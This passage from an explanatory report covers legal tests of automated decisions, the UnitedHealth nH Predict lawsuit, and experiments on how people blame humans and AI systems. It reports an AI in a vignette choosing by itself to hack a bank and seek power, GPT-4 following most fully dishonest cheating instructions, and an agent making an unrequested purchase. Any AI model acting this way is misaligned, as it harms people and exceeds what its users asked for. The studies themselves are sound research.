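The clerk's agreement rate is 95% wherever the five disagreements fall, but the result of the SCHUFA test depends on which applicants they involve. If the clerk refused five people who had passed, then all 20 people who failed were refused too, as in OQ's case, and the agency's scoring probably counts as a decision. If the clerk instead lent to five people who had failed, the bank refused 15 of the 20, and 75% is hard to describe as "almost all".

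The other three tests depend more on how the clerk works. A careful clerk and a nominal one could both match the score 95 times. The careful clerk reads the payslips and bank statements in every file, understands what the score measures and is free to overrule it. The nominal clerk opens only the files that look incomplete and otherwise confirms the score.

| Test | Careful clerk | Nominal clerk |
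|---|---|---|
| EU, after SCHUFA | The agency's scoring may be a decision if nearly everyone who fails is refused | The agency's scoring is a decision if nearly everyone who fails is refused |
| United Kingdom | The clerk makes all 100 decisions | The decisions are solely automated, except in files the clerk properly reviewed |
| California | The rules do not apply | The rules apply wherever the clerk only confirmed the score |
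| Colorado, October draft | The law presumptively applies to 95 decisions, but the bank has good evidence in rebuttal | The law presumptively applies to 95 decisions, and the bank has little evidence in rebuttal |

The careful clerk's position is least certain in the EU. The Court inferred the score's importance from the pattern of refusals and did not consider a lender whose own review of the evidence usually leads to the same answer as the score. Such a lender could argue that the score did not play the "determining role" the Court described.

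Colorado's choice between its two definitions also matters most for the careful clerk. Under the first, the law would have covered the decision if the clerk gave the score more than trivial weight. Under the second, the bank can show that the payslips and statements mattered much more. The first proposal included the useful idea of recording the reviewer's own judgment before revealing the software's output. A bank that did this could show, under any of the four tests, how often its clerk changed an answer after seeing the score.

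### How often reviewers disagree with software

A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because careful reviewers would also agree more often with a more accurate score. A more informative test is to give reviewers some cases in which the software is known to be wrong and count how many they catch. Anthropic's experiment with coding agents worked this way, and most testers approved the dangerous command. That result can't be applied directly to loan officers.

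There is much less evidence from real decisions about people. The Wiesbaden court's phrase "almost all cases" describes banks' refusals, but it gives no percentage and doesn't show whether anyone had read the files. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. This suggests that nominal review is a problem in Britain, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers overrule software. Organizations hold records that could be used to measure this, but they have little reason to publish them.

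### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

A lawsuit in Minnesota may reveal some of those records. In 2023, the families of two deceased members of UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance under the US programme for older people, sued its parent company, UnitedHealth Group. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), they allege that the company breached the members' insurance agreements by using an AI program called nH Predict to deny post-acute care, such as a stay in a rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. They also allege that the program overrode doctors' decisions.

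UnitedHealth says nH Predict is only a guide. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business whose subsidiary developed the program, said it helps inform providers and families about the care a patient may need, in the facility and at home. The spokesperson said coverage decisions are based on the criteria of the federal Medicare agency and the terms of the member's plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). If this is correct, the program informs or recommends, and employees make the coverage decisions.

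Reporting by the health news outlet STAT is harder to reconcile with that account. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT said internal documents showed that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so if the goal applied to each patient, staff could not have added even one day without missing it. If it applied to the average across many patients, they could have extended one stay and shortened another, but they would have had little freedom to conclude that patients in general needed longer.

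Both accounts could be partly true. Employees may have applied Medicare's criteria to every claim while their managers judged them by how closely they followed the projection. In the SCHUFA ruling, the court looked at how strongly lenders relied on a score, not at what the agency called it. Under that approach, the word "guide" would matter little. But the families' case is based on the insurance agreements, not on a law about automated decisions, so they must show that the insurer's use of the program broke those agreements.

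In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting all or part of the families' requests in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The documents include internal records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgment (Albarazi, 2026, *UnitedHealth Must Reveal Nitty-Gritty In Claim Denial AI Case*). The order does not establish whether the allegations are true.

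The families want to represent other members in a class action. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise a defence to the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026)). The most useful evidence on the program's role would compare the days it projected with the days UnitedHealth paid for, especially for patients whose own doctors had recommended a longer stay.

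## Experiments on who is blamed when AI advises or acts

UnitedHealth and the families suing it disagree about whether nH Predict guided employees' decisions or in effect made them. Psychologists have tested how much an AI system's role affects blame. In three recent sets of experiments, participants judged people who had followed advice from an AI system, given it instructions or worked beside it. In a fourth, researchers compared how often participants cheated for money when acting themselves and when acting through an AI.

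### Punishing someone who followed selfish advice

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, studied an AI system that only gives advice. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 and giving 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4 to choose either the selfish or the generous option.

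A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. They knew what the advice had recommended and whether a human or an AI had written it, but did not read the text. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the person who had made the choice. They also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all on that person) to 100 (all on the advisor).

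Participants spent an average of 5.41 points punishing people who had been selfish without any advice. They spent about a fifth less on people who had followed selfish advice (4.33 points if an AI had written it and 4.35 if a human had). They spent the most on people who had ignored generous advice (6.03 points if an AI had written it and 6.21 if a human had). A difference of more than about a third of a point between AI and human advice is unlikely, given the size of the study.

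Responsibility ratings did differ slightly. When someone had followed selfish advice, the average responsibility rating was 35.74 for an AI advisor and 37.79 for a human one (p = 0.036). In both cases, participants held the person who chose mostly responsible. This gap is weaker evidence than the punishment result because it is small and comes from an exploratory measure. Leib and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small to affect punishment, or that participants thought less about the advisor when they could punish only the person who had followed the advice.

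### The same crime by a human and by an AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied AI that acts rather than advises. Participants from Britain and the United States read about a bank hack that cost millions of dollars. They rated the blame of a man called Henry Brown and of an AI system on separate scales from 0 to 100.

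In the "medium agency" version, Henry asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and it chooses to hack bank accounts. In the "low agency" version, he tells it to hack them. About 160 people each read one of these two versions or a third. Another 160 read versions with the roles swapped, in which the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking.

| Instruction | Who gave it | Who hacked | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
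|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make money quickly | Human | AI | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| Make money quickly | AI | Human | 93.9 | 25.9 |
| Make money by hacking the bank | Human | AI | 86.8 | 47.5 |
| Make money by hacking the bank | AI | Human | 87.1 | 57.3 |

After the vague instruction, participants blamed whichever of the two did the hacking more. Swapping their roles changed average blame by 1.88 standard deviations for the human and 1.54 for the AI (Cohen's *d*, for which 0.8 is conventionally considered large). After the explicit instruction, participants blamed the human more in both roles.

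Carro and Lagnado attribute this to autonomy. A person can refuse an order to hack a bank, whereas participants may have thought that an AI would just carry it out. The ratings fit this explanation, since participants gave the human 87 points of blame for hacking on explicit orders and the AI only 47. But after the vague instruction, whoever committed the crime had also chosen it, so this version doesn't show whether participants assigned blame for the choice or for the act.

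Participants also put considerable blame on Henry when he had asked only for money. In the third version he asked for nothing. He told the AI that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and it decided by itself to seek power and money. Participants still rated his blame at 49.4.

A further experiment added a developer that had failed to test the AI's security properly. Henry's blame for the vague request fell to 36.4, even though this version had him leave the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. The AI's blame changed little, at 68.5, and the developer's was about 82. Participants therefore seem to have shifted blame to the company from the user rather than from the AI. This matters for the other studies of blame because they did not let participants hold a company responsible, although most people do so when surveyed about chatbot errors.

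### A lending error with no known culprit

Carro and Lagnado's participants knew who had decided to hack the bank, but when a person and an AI system work together, an organization may be unable to tell which of them made a mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this situation, with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team that processes loans at a bank. An audit traces a mistake to the team but not to either member. The second member is a colleague in some versions and an AI system in others.

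Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two. The table shows the share out of 100 they assigned to the first member, who was always human.

| Experiment | First member | Mistake | Share with a human partner | Share with an AI partner | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant | Discrimination | 40.8 | 47.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 | Another employee | Falsified finances | 51.4 | 64.6 | 0.71 |
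| 2 | Another employee | Wrong file numbers | 53.8 | 65.0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | The participant | Unaffordable loans | 48.5 | 58.9 | 0.52 |
| 4 | The participant | Discrimination | 45.3 | 55.6 | 0.46 |
| 4 | Another employee | Discrimination | 55.1 | 64.1 | 0.40 |

In every comparison, the human's share of the responsibility was 7 to 13 points larger when the partner was an AI. This was true even when participants imagined themselves on the team and had a reason to blame the AI. In the first experiment, however, they still gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility (47.8) and the AI the rest.

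Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as less free to choose its actions. In the second experiment, ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 points of an average 12.2-point effect. However, participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so their responsibility answers could have influenced their autonomy ratings. Two other explanations, that an AI partner threatens people's self-worth and that people think it has less of a mind, did not account for the effect.

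The slider may also exaggerate the result. Participants could not assign responsibility to the bank or the software's supplier, so any responsibility they hesitated to give to a machine had to go to the employee. The researchers did not preregister the experiments, but the effect appeared in all four.

### Cheating through an AI

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a paper in *Nature*, examined what people do when software acts for them. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make more money by lying. In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it in one of three ways:

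- **Rules.** They specified which number the program should report for each possible roll. About 75% were honest.
- **Training data.** They chose one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. About 50% chose the honest set.
- **A goal.** They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 15% chose full accuracy.

Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their rates of honesty were nearly the same as in the first experiment.

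The figure for the dial needs some care because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. People who picked a setting at random would have appeared honest about 14% of the time, but only about 14% of them would have chosen maximum profit. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose maximum profit, at least twice the share expected from random choice.

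Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more when they can get a dishonest result without spelling out the lie. The pattern fits this explanation but isn't direct evidence of motive, and the researchers couldn't draw a clear conclusion from participants' reports of their moral emotions.

People did not clearly ask an AI to cheat more than they asked another person to. In a later experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both an AI and a person. About a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating, with no significant difference between the two. In a similar experiment on reporting taxable income, 695 participants intended the AI to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%. This difference was significant but much smaller than the differences between interfaces.

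GPT-4 carried out 93% of the fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll task and 61% in the tax task, compared with 42% and 26% for people. Three other models also complied with most such requests. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current systems may behave differently. The effect of the interface doesn't depend on these models, because the first two experiments used simple algorithms.

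### Vague instructions, more cheating and less blame

Together, these experiments suggest that setting a vague goal makes cheating easier and also reduces the blame on the person who sets it. Köbis and colleagues' participants cheated most when they only had to set a goal. In Carro and Lagnado's scenarios, Henry's blame was 87 when he told the AI to hack the bank and 50 when he asked it only to make money. Someone who hopes for a dishonest result therefore has a reason to leave the method to the software. Observers might be harsher if they knew that a user had expected a dishonest result, but nothing in Henry's story suggested that he had.

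In the studies of blame, people usually blamed an AI less than a human in the same position. The gap was two points for advisors and about 20 for hacking after a vague instruction. These figures don't show that the gap grows as an AI moves from advising to acting, because the studies used different scales and kinds of harm.

The findings conflict on whether people blame the human or the AI more. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed Henry less than the AI that chose to hack the bank, but Nyilasy and colleagues' participants mostly blamed bank employees more than their AI partners. The most likely reason is that the first group was told the AI had chosen the crime, while the second didn't know who the culprit was. People may hold an AI responsible when the evidence clearly points to it, and otherwise assume that the human was in charge. No experiment has tested this by varying the evidence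 within a single scenario.

The results in *Who's to Blame?* are harder to reconcile. Meier, Wylie and Laham had 628 people judge humans and machines that acted independently in settings such as driving and medicine. In the first two studies, participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and blamed humans and machines about equally. Perhaps people blame an AI less only when it seems to be working under a person's direction, as it did in Henry's case.

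### Blame is not liability

Participants can put 74 points of blame on an AI system, but a court cannot order the system to pay. California's AB 316 prevents developers and users from simply blaming the system's autonomy, but, as *Acting with AI* (2026) notes, such legislation does not settle how they should share responsibility. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law can give weight to what an AI system does without making it a legal person, and so keep humans responsible. That approach could accommodate the public's sense that the AI did wrong while leaving someone who can pay.

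Public opinion affects liability more directly when a jury must decide whether someone acted reasonably. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, put that question to 1,202 American adults. In their scenario, a cancer patient deteriorates after her doctor accepts or rejects an AI system's advice on her chemotherapy dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

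A doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it had not. For a nonstandard dose, the scores were 5.16 and 4.74, so the AI's agreement raised the score by 0.42 points in both cases. The benefit was clear only for the nonstandard dose among 248 German doctors, whose colleagues advise courts in such cases, and only for the standard dose among 1,358 German laypeople.

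These effects are modest, and they come from individuals answering an online survey, not from juries that had heard expert witnesses. But they are consistent with the punishment results, in which people who had followed selfish advice lost less money. If real jurors react similarly, doctors have a reason to agree with the software. This would discourage the independent review expected of human reviewers under British and Californian rules on automated decisions.

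### Participants who knew the AI's role

None of these experiments measures how people assign blame after misjudging an AI system's role. Leib and colleagues told participants who had written the advice, and Carro and Lagnado described exactly what Henry and the AI had each done. Nyilasy and colleagues hid who was at fault, but participants knew their partner was an AI. Participants in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues instructed software themselves, but they first saw demonstrations of how it worked.

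Fowler, by contrast, thought his agent was only searching for eggs. He might blame the agent or OpenAI for the purchase, while an observer who saw only the order might blame him. To test this, researchers could have participants use an agent that unexpectedly buys something, then ask them who was responsible. They could then ask observers the same question, showing some the original request and others only the receipt.
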